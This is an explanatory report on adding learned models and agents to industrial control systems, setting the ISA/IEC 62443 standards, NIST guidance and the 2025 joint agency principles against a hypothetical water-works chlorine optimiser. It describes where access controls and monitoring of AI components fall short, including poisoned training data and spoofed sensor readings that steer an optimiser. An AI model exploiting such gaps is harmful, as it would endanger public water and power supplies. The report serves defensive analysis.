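# AI in industrial control systems: what security standards cover, where they fall short, and the case for limits and monitoring

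## Industrial control systems and where AI is being added

An industrial control system (ICS) is the combination of sensors, computers, operator screens and machinery that runs an industrial process, such as a refinery, a power station or a water works. It is the industrial part of operational technology (OT), which covers programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers distinguish OT from information technology (IT), which handles records, payments and messages. An IT fault may lose or expose data, whereas an OT fault may cause physical damage, such as a burst pipe.

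Most ICS software follows an engineer's instructions until an engineer changes them. Operators now also add learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These range from small models that predict when a pump will fail, which plants have used for years, to agents that write and install control programs using large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle to contain. They think the stakes are higher this time because a failed control system at a utility may leave people without water, whereas a failed model at a bank may mean a needless fraud alert.

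How much damage a learned component can cause depends largely on where it sits in the plant and what it can do from there, so this section describes the plant first.

### The control loop

The basic unit of an ICS is the control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the current final edition of a standard reference. (A draft successor came out on 21 September 2026, with comments due by 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*.)

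In this hypothetical example, a water works disinfects its water with chlorine. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine in milligrams per litre (mg/L) and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs in a fixed cycle. The PLC compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, of an illustrative 1.2 mg/L. It then commands an actuator, in this case a dosing pump, to add a little more or less chlorine. The chlorine level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the process repeats.

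The rule inside the controller is usually short. A common one is PID control, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. If e(t) is the error at time t, that is, the setpoint minus the measurement, the controller computes its output u(t) as

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

If the sensor reads 1.1 mg/L, the error is 0.1 mg/L, and the first term speeds up the pump in proportion. If the shortfall persists, the integral term grows and speeds up the pump further. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshoot. Engineers choose the three constants when they commission the plant, and afterwards the controller's task is largely fixed.

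The formula includes no check on whether 1.2 mg/L is the right target. If the setpoint were 3 mg/L, the controller would still drive the error toward zero. The works therefore has a permitted range for the setpoint, from 0.8 to 1.8 mg/L. Too little chlorine lets microbes survive in the pipes, and too much makes the water unpleasant and eventually unhealthy to drink. A person or program that can change the setpoint can alter the chlorine level without touching the controller's logic.

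Loops can also nest, with the result of one setting the target for another. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for supervisory and lower-level loops. In many plants a supervisory program sends setpoints to the local controllers; in others an operator enters them on a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI). At the invented works, operators used to adjust the chlorine setpoint by hand as the weather and demand changed. The works has now added a learned optimiser, a model trained on several years of plant records. Every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, it takes in the latest flow, temperature and chlorine readings and proposes a new setpoint. The optimiser forms a slow outer loop around the PLC and its PID rule, which are unchanged.

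Hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, a separate system that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort the equipment in a plant by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the machinery at Level 0 to the company's business systems at Levels 4 and 5. On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven other US and allied bodies. The document lists established and potential uses of AI at each Purdue level.

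| Level | What sits there | At the invented water works | Uses of AI in the joint principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Operator's screen for the chlorine plant | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
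| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian, the database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning, purchasing, billing | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of combined OT and IT data |

Security standards build on this layering by grouping equipment into zones and controlling the conduits between them. But the layers describe functions, and a modern plant's network doesn't have to be wired to match them. NIST also describes an architecture for networked industrial devices in which the enterprise tier can issue control commands to the tiers below through a platform that may run in a cloud data centre. An optimiser hosted there does a Level 2 or Level 3 job from outside the plant.

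### Safety first, and old machines

Computer security has three standard aims: confidentiality (keeping information from those who should not see it), integrity (preventing improper changes to it) and availability (having it when needed). In office systems, confidentiality and integrity usually come first. According to NIST, OT operators typically put integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, and safety ahead of all three. In the chlorine loop, an intruder learns very little from reading the sensor value but can cause a town's water to be wrongly dosed by altering it. If the reading is lost for an hour, the works must run without it or stop.

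This ordering rules out some ordinary security practices. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, and access controls must not hamper an operator who has to act in an emergency. Locking a login screen after three wrong passwords is sensible on a payroll system, but on a pump's control panel it could dangerously prevent an operator from stopping the pump. Rebooting a component, a routine fix in offices, may halt production, and operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead.

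Learned components weaken the case for ranking confidentiality low. They need large collections of process data, often held in one place, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that an attacker who obtains such a collection can use it to target a particular physical effect. An outsider learns little from one chlorine reading, but could build a working model of the plant from five years of readings and the accompanying pump commands.

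NIST puts the lifetime of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, "and sometimes longer". Plants keep old controllers because they still work, because replacing them requires an outage, and because the vendor and the operator must both test any change thoroughly. Some controllers run on operating systems that no longer receive security fixes. In a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, 42% named equipment they cannot patch as their biggest cybersecurity risk, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). One respondent described "decades-old OT" on modern networks. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so readers should treat the percentage with some caution, but NIST's account gives good reason to expect the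 problem.

Old controllers seldom have the memory or computing power to run a sizable model, so the practical option is to run it on a newer server beside them or in the cloud and send its targets to the controllers over the network. The pairing is awkward because the controller predates the model's vendor, which may retrain the model every few months.

### Four kinds of learned component

Predictive models are the oldest and most common kind. They estimate something about the process, such as the remaining life of a bearing or whether a vibration pattern is abnormal, and CISA and ASD's ACSC place them mainly at Levels 0 to 3. Most lead to an alert or a maintenance order, but some affect machinery more directly. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes visual inspection models embedded in control logic, where a fixed program acts on the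 model's output. The model does not command the robot arm itself, but when it classifies a part as faulty, the program moves the arm in response.

Learned optimisers and controllers choose values for the process itself. An optimiser selects setpoints and leaves an ordinary controller to hold them, as at the water works. A learned controller replaces some or all of the PID rule, so that a trained model computes the pump command directly. Optimisers belong at Level 2 or 3, where supervisory programs already issue setpoints, and learned controllers belong at Level 1. The joint principles' examples for Levels 2 and 3 cover only detecting faults, predicting maintenance and advising operators, which suggests that the agencies did not regard optimisers that act on their own as the typical case.

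Language-model assistants answer questions from engineers and operators, summarise alarms and draft control programs from a written description. The joint principles put language models at Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant. That placement fits an assistant that writes reports, but it is a poorer fit for the programming assistants that Liu and colleagues describe, because an engineer tests the assistants' programs and then loads them into a PLC at Level 1. Unlike the rest of the plant's software, language models can give different answers to the same question, because their makers usually build in some randomness.

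Agents take actions as well as producing text or numbers. CISA and ASD's ACSC define them as software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates actions autonomously. The joint principles list them, too, at Levels 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues want to put agents at the centre of the control system. In their demonstration, an agent running on the language model DeepSeek V4 received a written description of a sorting task, wrote the control program, installed it on a small computer and started it. When asked for a version that could sort several types of product, the agent modified the program to use a camera and a vision model. Every step of both tasks succeeded without human help after the prompt.

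In this demonstration, three coloured lights represented the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. It shows that an agent can write and install a simple control program, but it does not show how such a program would cope with a jammed belt. Liu and colleagues stress that the agent never drives the actuators itself. The fixed logic it has written does so, which they regard as safer. Their argument is reasonable on timing and predictability, but the arrangement also gives the agent broader power than the chlorine optimiser has. The optimiser can change one number that a program uses, while an agent that installs programs can change the program itself, including any line that checks whether the number is acceptable.

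### Reading, recommending and writing

AI components of the same kind can have different amounts of authority. For example, the waterworks could give the same chlorine model any of three levels of authority.

A model with read-only access receives plant data and displays a forecast, for example, that chlorine at the outlet will fall to 0.9 mg/L by evening if nothing changes. Operators decide how to respond. If the model is allowed to recommend actions, the screen shows a specific change, such as raising the setpoint from 1.2 to 1.3 mg/L, and an operator enters the new value or ignores the suggestion. If the model is allowed to write, its server sends 1.3 to the PLC, and the pump responds.

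CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly distinguish between passive and active AI. For passive systems, they advise feeding the recommendations into the plant's existing process for managing changes. Their worked example is a maintenance predictor that has read-only access to plant data and gives advice for people to act on. They urge caution with active systems, which influence control directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it.

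Whether a tool reads or recommends depends on what people do with its output, but whether it can write depends on how it is connected. A tool has write access if it can technically send values or commands to the control system, whatever the operating manual says about its use. Suppose the works adds an "approve" button, so that the operator clicks once and the optimiser's server transmits the setpoint. The staff will probably describe the tool as advisory, but in security terms it has write access, because an intruder who controls the server, or a fault in its software, may be able to send a value without the click.

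The line between AI tools that recommend actions and tools that take them is less stable than it looks. If a tool sends its recommendations over a connection that can also carry commands, a single configuration change could let it act on its own. A tool with read-only access can affect the process only if someone acts on its output.

### How many plants have given AI write access

The most direct figures come from *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a survey published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and written by its instructor Michael Hoffman. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 37% of organisations are piloting or already using AI to automate OT, optimise production or control a process. Of the operational deployments, 26% can send values or commands to the control system, usually through the cloud. Another 26% of respondents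 did not know whether theirs could.

If the write-access question covered the same 37%, roughly one organisation in ten in the sample (0.37 × 0.26 ≈ 0.096) has AI that can write to its control systems, and about as many do not know whether they do.

The uncertainty may come from how these systems are assembled. Each typically joins an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and according to Help Net Security, the SANS survey found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. The AI supplier knows its software and the vendor knows its controllers, but nobody maps the path between them. Some respondents may also have been security staff who had not asked the process engineers. In that case, the plants may understand their systems better than the survey suggests, but the staff who have to protect the connection would still not know what it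 can do.

These percentages should be read with caution. OPSWAT, a security vendor that gains from alarming numbers, sponsored the work. GovEvents lists the SANS webcast of 6 October 2026 among the events OPSWAT sponsors, and OPSWAT's director of product marketing presented at it. Neither SANS's public announcement nor Help Net Security's account gives the number of respondents, so the margin of error is unknown. The figure of 696 practitioners associated with SANS comes from a different survey, the general ICS/OT security survey that Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) covers.

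Other surveys give very different totals, mostly because they count different things. Cisco, which sells industrial networks, polled more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries and found 61% actively deploying AI at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026). But Cisco's definition of "industrial AI" includes quality inspection and other uses across manufacturing, utilities and transport. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, only 19% used AI across four or more operational areas. Agents are rarer still, at least in security work. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises a Takepoint Research survey, conducted for two security vendors and a trade publication, in which 5.0% of respondents had agents in production for an OT security function and another 16.2% were running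 a pilot or proof of concept.

Of these surveys, only the SANS one measures write access, and its 26% figure has no independent check. The finding that many operators do not know what their AI can reach has better support. In the Takepoint survey, only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly affect the physical process, safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running.

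## What industrial security standards require, and how they treat an AI component

A plant that follows ISA/IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial automation and control systems, has to draw much of that map before it connects anything. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) develop the series together. According to ISASecure, ISA's certification programme, the standards treat the staff and working procedures that affect the process as part of the automation system, along with the equipment.

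Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* that the 62443 series is voluntary unless a contract or a national rule requires it. They contrast it with the NERC CIP rules for the North American power grid, under which operators face audits and fines. The EU's NIS2 directive falls between the two, because it requires energy companies to manage cyber risk but doesn't prescribe a technical standard. Regulators in several member states have begun to accept 62443 as a way to show compliance with the directive.

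### Who has to do what

The standards divide the work by role. The asset owner, here the water works, is accountable for the system and decides how much risk to accept. An integrator designs and installs the system, a maintenance provider looks after it, and product suppliers develop the components. If the optimiser runs in a data centre, there is also a cloud service provider. *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (IEC, 2025), part 1-6 of the series, defines that role for the first time. IEC describes the most relevant parts of the series as follows.

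| Part | Mainly for | What it covers | At the invented water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Asset owner | The security programme: policies, procedures, staff | Who may switch the optimiser on or off |
| 2-4 | Integrator, maintenance provider | Security capabilities during installation and upkeep | How an engineering firm connects the optimiser's server |
| 3-2 | Asset owner, integrator | Risk assessment, zones, conduits, target security levels | Which equipment the server may reach |
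| 3-3 | Integrator | Security requirements for the whole control system | How the PLC, server and screens work together securely |
| 4-1 | Product supplier | A secure development process | How the optimiser's vendor designs, tests and fixes its software |
| 4-2 | Product supplier | Technical requirements for single components | What security functions the PLC and the optimiser must have |

By making the asset owner accountable, 62443 partly addresses the SANS finding that no single party documents what the assembled system can do. The owner can't leave that question to the suppliers.

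### From risk assessment to security level

Part 3-2 sets out seven steps, which ISAGCA, ISA's industry alliance for cybersecurity, presents as a flowchart. The plant first identifies the system to be assessed, using network drawings and an inventory that includes outside services. It then estimates the initial risk, drawing on any existing hazard studies, and divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. If the initial risk is higher than the plant will tolerate, it assesses each zone and conduit in detail. Finally, it documents the resulting requirements and assumptions, and the asset owner approves them.

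Suppose the works puts the PLC, the chlorine sensor, the dosing pump and the operator's screen in a control zone, and the optimiser's server in its own zone. One conduit carries flow, temperature and chlorine readings to the server. Another carries a single number, the setpoint, back to the PLC. A third lets the vendor update the optimiser. The office network has no conduit to the PLC.

Each zone and conduit then gets a target security level from 1 to 4, based on how strong an attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or coincidental misuse. Level 2 covers attackers with simple means and generic skills, and level 3 covers those with sophisticated means and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 adds extensive resources and high motivation, which Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues associate with nation states.

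The level is a list of seven numbers, one for each of the series' foundational requirements, because a single number would be too crude. One of IEC's examples is (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). The fourth number is for data confidentiality, which that zone evidently needs less than the protection of its software. To reach a level, the plant must meet every requirement attached to it or use a compensating countermeasure. For example, the plant might put an old PLC that can't check who sent a message behind a gateway that can.

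A model's unintentional mistake is hard to place on this scale because it involves no skill or motivation. The closest fit is level 1, which covers coincidental misuse and has the weakest requirements for software.

### What the suppliers must show

Part 4-1 requires a supplier to document the threats to its product, define security requirements, test against them and provide security updates. Part 4-2 lists the security functions that the finished component must have, whether it is an embedded device such as the PLC or a software application such as the optimiser. Independent bodies certify suppliers and products against both parts.

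The evidence for a certificate therefore concerns attacks on the product. The optimiser's vendor would have to show that an outsider can't tamper with the software, and it could show this even if the model chooses poor setpoints in hot weather.

### What NIST's guide adds

NIST's SP 800-82 Revision 3 (Stouffer et al.) gives advice on similar topics, and organisations outside the US government may use it voluntarily. Its most distinctive addition is an "overlay" that adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to OT, with separate baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

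The guide starts from impact rather than the strength of the attacker. A plant that could make a town ill counts as high-impact whether or not anyone capable wants to attack it. This suits a learned component better, since a wrong setpoint does the same harm whether or not someone intended it. But the controls that follow are still security controls. The guide has sections on topics as specific as wireless communications and time synchronisation, but no section heading on AI or machine learning.

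### The optimiser under the seven requirements

The first foundational requirement is identification and authentication. Every user must prove its identity before the system accepts anything from it, and the standards count software processes and devices as users. The optimiser's server might present a digital certificate to the PLC, which stops an intruder's laptop from posing as the optimiser. However, part 3-3 requires software processes to identify themselves only from level 2 upward. At level 1 the requirement covers only human users, so a works that aimed no higher could connect the optimiser without giving it an identity. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues also note that many legacy protocols cannot authenticate a sender, so a forged command looks the same as a genuine one.

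Use control governs what an identified user may do. The works would let the optimiser write only the chlorine setpoint. An intruder who took over the server could then change the setpoint but couldn't rewrite the pump's program. The baseline is again weaker for software than for people. SEW-Eurodrive's *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, which gives a level 1 conformity table for one of the company's products, lists authorisation of software processes as an enhancement to the basic requirement. Part 3-3 makes that enhancement compulsory from level 2.

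System integrity means protection against unauthorised changes to software and messages. An integrity check should catch someone replacing the optimiser's model file, or altering a setpoint from 1.3 to 1.7 mg/L on its way to the PLC. It is less clear whether such a check can reveal anything about a model trained on poisoned data.

Data confidentiality would protect both the live readings and the years of plant records the model is built on. IEC notes that a plant with no need for secrecy can set the level for data confidentiality to 1 or to none, but a plant that keeps its entire operating history on one server should set it higher.

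Zones and conduits implement the requirement for restricted data flow. If ransomware reaches the optimiser's server through the vendor's update connection, the boundary of the control zone should keep it from spreading to the PLC. The same boundary rules would block the optimiser's software from contacting an unapproved outside AI service.

The sixth requirement, timely response to events, means the works must be able to detect security violations, alert the right people and keep evidence. This can shorten a failure but doesn't prevent one. If the works logs all 96 setpoints a day with their times, an extra command at 3:07 a.m., between two scheduled ones, would suggest that someone else was using the server.

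Resource availability protects essential functions, which IEC defines as those needed for health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. Chlorine dosing is an essential function, unlike optimisation, so the PLC should keep dosing at the last accepted setpoint if the server crashes or a bug makes it send thousands of messages a second.

### The argument that existing standards suffice

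Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, told *Food Engineering* in May 2026 that plants following 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI" (*Control AI Access in the OT Environment*). Reynolds argued that zones and conduits let through only communication the plant has explicitly allowed, so by default they block an embedded model from communicating outside its zone.

One strength of this argument is that it doesn't depend on understanding the model. Staff at the works don't have to predict what the model will do in every situation. They only have to list the messages it may send, which for the chlorine optimiser means one entry. The network enforces that list even if the model behaves in a way its developers didn't expect.

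Evidence from past breaches also supports Reynolds. Food Engineering cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. The breaches occurred in business systems, so they are weak evidence about industrial equipment such as valves and pumps, but they suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped in many cases. Two employees of Rockwell Automation, which sells control systems, express similar views in the article. Lee Coffey thinks AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security, and Lauren Blocker thinks connected systems are only as secure as the controls around them, with or without AI.

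The wording of the standards also does not exclude learned components. An optimiser is a software process, and the requirements for identity and permissions apply to software processes regardless of how they work internally. *AI and Machine Learning in Automation*, a guest post by Vaibhav Malik on ISAGCA's blog, discusses models that continuously adjust setpoints and recommends mostly familiar measures for them: segmentation, least privilege, backups and the ability to restore an earlier version.

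A defender of the standards can add that the uncertainty about write access in the SANS survey exists because operators haven't followed them. An operator who had completed the seven steps of part 3-2 would know what the AI could reach, because the drawings would show the server, the outside services and the conduits.

This argument is convincing for traffic that nobody has allowed. It depends on Reynolds's condition that a plant follows the series, and many plants follow it only in part. More fundamentally, even at a plant that meets every requirement, the argument doesn't cover traffic through the setpoint conduit, which exists for the optimiser to use.

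### A permitted command that is wrong

During a heatwave, chlorine breaks down faster in the warmer water, so the invented works should dose more of it to protect the far end of the network. The optimiser's training data includes few such days. It wrongly treats the conditions as those of a quiet spring weekend and sends a setpoint of 0.8 mg/L, the bottom of the permitted range.

The server has a valid certificate and permission to write this value. Nobody has altered its software or the message, which travels along the approved conduit. The log records a routine event at the usual time, and every machine is running. The system meets all seven requirements, but by evening the homes furthest from the works have too little chlorine in their water.

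The standards offer some protection against bad values through Part 4-2, which requires a component to validate its input before acting on it. The works could use this requirement to make the PLC reject a setpoint of 3 mg/L, but it wouldn't stop 0.8, which is acceptable on most days. An assessor may also test something much narrower. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), a shared Linux base for industrial products, met the requirement by passing a test that sent it many malformed network messages. That test is reasonable for a platform with no physical process of its own, but it shows only that the software can handle malformed input, and the optimiser's message is well formed.

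Part 4-2 also requires deterministic output, meaning a component should put its outputs into a predetermined state when it can't operate normally. The requirement covers failures and doesn't rule out unpredictable models. An optimiser that picks a bad number without any sign of a fault is still operating normally in this sense, so it wouldn't trigger the requirement.

Part 3-3 comes closest with dual approval, which requires two people to approve any action that could seriously affect the process. That could stop the 0.8 setpoint if either person noticed the weather. But dual approval is compulsory only at level 4, which operators choose to protect a plant against powerful attackers, not because they distrust a model. With 96 setpoints a day, it would also require 192 approvals, and few people would still be considering them carefully by the end of the day.

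Defenders of the standards can make a better case from part 3-2, under which the works could write "optimiser lowers chlorine too far in hot weather" into its risk assessment and set a higher minimum for warm days. A good engineer would do this, but only if they thought of the risk. The requirements in part 3-3 include rules for password strength but none for the quality of a model's decisions. Two works could therefore both comply with the series even if only one had a sensible limit for hot days.

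One could also fairly object that bad judgement isn't a security problem. A tired operator could type 0.8 on the same afternoon, and nobody would blame 62443. The current draft of part 1-1 partly supports this objection. According to *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), the draft defines security as freedom from unauthorised access and from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". The optimiser's command was authorised, and though one might stretch "accidental change" to cover it, the optimiser changed the value as its makers intended.

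The objection is right about the scope of the series, but that scope is hard to maintain in practice. A plant has established ways to vet an operator, such as training and supervised shifts, but ISA's *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a position paper of November 2025, acknowledges that for machine learning there is "no well-established assurance regime and a lack of clear standards". It also describes 62443 as a flexible and comprehensive framework for current and future vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true only if a model's poor decisions don't count as vulnerabilities.

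The other reason is that an attacker may want this kind of command. Someone could feed the optimiser false temperature readings until it asks for 0.8, and the PLC would receive the same message as it would if the optimiser had made a mistake. The Industroyer malware also used correctly formed commands. According to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, it sent them to circuit breakers in Kyiv on 17 December 2016 and cut power to about 225,000 customers for an hour. Monitoring tools that couldn't interpret the protocol couldn't distinguish these commands from authorised ones.

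Industroyer is evidence that checking the form of a command isn't enough. But it was an intruder, not an approved component, so better segmentation and authentication might have kept it out. The attack therefore doesn't show that a plant can follow 62443 in full and still suffer one like it. Some practitioners already look beyond whether a command was authorised. Blocker advises plants to treat unexpected changes to process variables as a possible sign of compromise, even when the changes come through authenticated accounts.

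IEC has discussed two ideas that would go further, zero trust and trustworthiness. In part 1-6, it explains that traditional security defends a perimeter and trusts the users and devices inside to act responsibly. Under zero trust, a system instead checks identity and permission at every request. In one of IEC's examples, a device must also match its usual behaviour before it gets access. Trustworthiness means continually verifying that a service has all the properties expected of it. Sensible setpoints could be one of those properties. Reynolds holds that zones and conduits already align with zero trust, but IEC states that the series does not yet discuss zero trust or trustworthiness.

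### How the series takes in new technology

No current or planned part of 62443 has AI or machine learning in its title. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Rudy Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series, listed seven recent publications and 11 parts in progress, on subjects such as patch management, service providers and evaluation methods. ISA's latest technical report in the series, ISA-TR62443-2-2-2025, is about how asset owners combine technical and organisational measures in daily operation. A draft may well mention AI in its text, but the titles show that the committee has not yet given the subject its own document.

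Part 1-6, published in December 2025, indicates what such a document might look like. It covers the industrial internet of things (IIoT), meaning plant devices with their own network connections, often to a cloud service. IEC acknowledges that much of the series was written before these devices were common, but considers it a strong basis for securing them. The document's 35 pages go through the existing requirements and advise asset owners on how to apply each to connected devices. They also list gaps for the committee to fill when it revises the main parts. The document lapses automatically after four years.

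The committee publishes guidance first and changes the requirements afterwards. This worked reasonably well for connected devices, because they mainly moved functions and created new paths between them, which zones and conduits can describe. Learned components fit less easily. Belliardi, who was giving personal opinions, argues that AI in manufacturing must still meet the current standards, but that those standards depend on stable roles, quantifiable risks and incidents that engineers can reproduce. An agent can change roles, its behaviour makes the risk hard to quantify, and the same input may not produce the same fault twice. An AI counterpart to part 1-6 would have to do more than refer readers to existing requirements.

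The standards committee can revise the series faster, and make large changes, when a regulator asks for them. In March 2026, the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to the 2019 text of part 4-2, with comments open until 5 June, to align it with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) revises requirements throughout and adds a full evaluation method, with criteria for deciding whether a component meets each requirement.

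The regulator did not ask about AI. The draft adds more than two dozen definitions, including "intended use" and "sensitive information", and replaces the list of abbreviations, but neither list has an entry for AI or machine learning. The draft redefines a security level as a set of measures that supports a degree of risk reduction, but still separates the upper levels by the attacker's means, skills and motivation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that none of the product-specific standards in the wider programme for the Act covers AI products, which leaves providers of agents to assess themselves against general standards written for other kinds of failure.

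Work on industrial AI has begun elsewhere in IEC. Belliardi's committee has a 22-member ad hoc group on AI in industrial automation, and another group is writing IEC 63718, a series on industrial agents. The first part, on fundamentals, is in progress, and four more are in preparation. Belliardi wants security considered in the series from the start. Belliardi also thinks security standards for plants that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than the corresponding work on functional safety, and further behind.

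## Guidance and law written for AI in industrial control

Governments have been quicker than standards committees to write about AI in industrial plants, but most of what they have published is guidance, which an operator may follow, adapt or ignore. A technical standard such as ISA/IEC 62443 has requirements precise enough for an assessor to check, but it too binds nobody until a contract or a law refers to it. Law binds the people it names from a set date, with penalties for those who don't comply. The invented water works could therefore have no obligations under a long government document about systems like its optimiser, while the optimiser's vendor has legal duties under an EU regulation that covers almost every kind of digital product.

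### The 2025 joint principles

The joint principles of December 2025 are the guidance closest to the water works' situation. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote them with the artificial intelligence security centre of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies "encourage" operators to act on the advice, but set no compliance date or penalty.

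The agencies define AI broadly enough to include ladder logic, the diagram-like language engineers use to program many PLCs. By that definition, most plants have used AI for decades. The agencies therefore focus on machine learning, language models and agents, which they think raise more complex safety and security questions. They add that operators may also apply the advice to older statistical models and rule-based automation.

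The first of the four principles is to understand AI, including how it fails and who is responsible for it at each stage from design to maintenance. Staff who rely on a model can lose the skill to run the plant without it, so the agencies suggest training them to check its output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. At the water works, a technician could test a sample of the outlet water by hand.

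Under the second principle, the operator considers whether the plant needs AI at all. The agencies advise looking first at established technology. For chlorine, a fixed rule that raises the setpoint when the water is warm might achieve most of what the optimiser does, and engineers could read the whole rule in a minute. If the operator still wants AI, its contract with the vendor should settle where the model runs, who may train on the plant's data, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and how to switch the AI features off. The agencies also want vendors to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes further than the usual duty to disclose security flaws, because a vendor that discovered the optimiser's weakness in hot weather would have to warn the operator even though no attacker could use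 it to break in.

The third principle covers governance and testing. The operator assigns responsibility for the AI, includes it in existing risk assessments and security audits, and tries it on test equipment before using it in production. Early tests can be crude and quick, but later ones should use realistic systems, with real hardware connected where possible. The fourth principle covers oversight and failsafes. The operator lists its AI components, logs their inputs and outputs, sets bounds for safe behaviour and plans how to bypass a component that fails. The agencies write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly.

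The document's worked example leaves much to the reader. A fictional operator wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator's targets are a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The safety and security requirements include only one number, an 80% ceiling on network bandwidth use. False alarms must be "rare", but the term is not defined. The only risk listed is that the operator might replace equipment too early. The example omits the risk of a missed warning, which seems more serious because the generator would then fail in service.

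The water works' optimiser would also fit poorly with two of the recommendations. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no lasting access back in, but the optimiser needs a return path for its setpoints. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Neither recommendation forbids the optimiser, and the agencies discuss safeguards for active systems, so the works could switch it to automatic and still claim to have followed the document. The vagueness is defensible, because agencies writing for dams, factories and power stations at once cannot choose a safe chlorine level. But nobody else has to choose one either, unless a regulator or the operator's own risk assessment requires it.

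### Ten risks, mostly without an attacker

The agencies' table of AI risks is perhaps the most useful part of the document for readers who already know the 62443 series. The last column below shows how each risk applies to the invented works.

| Risk | The agencies' concern | What it might look like at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Someone manipulates the data, model or software | An intruder alters the training records so that the optimiser underdoses |
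| Data quality | Good sensor data is hard to collect, and a central store of it helps attackers | A dirty chlorine sensor read low for months of the training period |
| Model drift | Conditions move away from the training data | The works starts drawing water from a new reservoir |
| Lack of explainability | Staff can't diagnose or correct a decision they can't follow | Nobody can say why the model asked for 0.8 mg/L |
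| Operator load and downtime | False alarms distract staff or stop the process | Operators start dismissing the optimiser's warnings unread |
| Regulatory compliance | A rule may require an audit trail that is hard to produce | The log holds the setpoints but no reasons for them |
| AI dependency | Staff miss what the AI misses and lose manual skills | The night shift hasn't set the chlorine by hand for a year |
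| Interoperability | Equipment uses different protocols and data formats | The server misreads the unit of a flow meter |
| Complexity | More parts make faults harder to trace | A bad dose could come from the sensor, PLC, server or cloud link |
| Reliability | AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone | The optimiser mistakes a heatwave for a spring weekend |

Nearly all of these risks can harm the plant without an attacker. The heatwave error, which met all seven 62443 requirements, belongs under reliability and perhaps drift. The agencies thus treat a model's poor decisions as part of what security staff should manage. They are bluntest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They don't rank the ten risks, estimate how often each occurs or cite incidents for them in the table, so operators with limited budgets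 get little help choosing safeguards.

### The standards the agencies point to

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned" to the use of AI in IT environments. They add that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and they tell operators to judge whether a given AI standard suits their plant.

Three documents come from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. TS 104 223 sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems, with 13 principles arranged by stage of the system's life, from design to disposal. TR 104 128 is a guide to securing these systems in practice, and TR 104 048 covers the security of the data supply chain, the route by which training data reaches a model. An ETSI technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, whereas a technical report (TR) only provides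 information.

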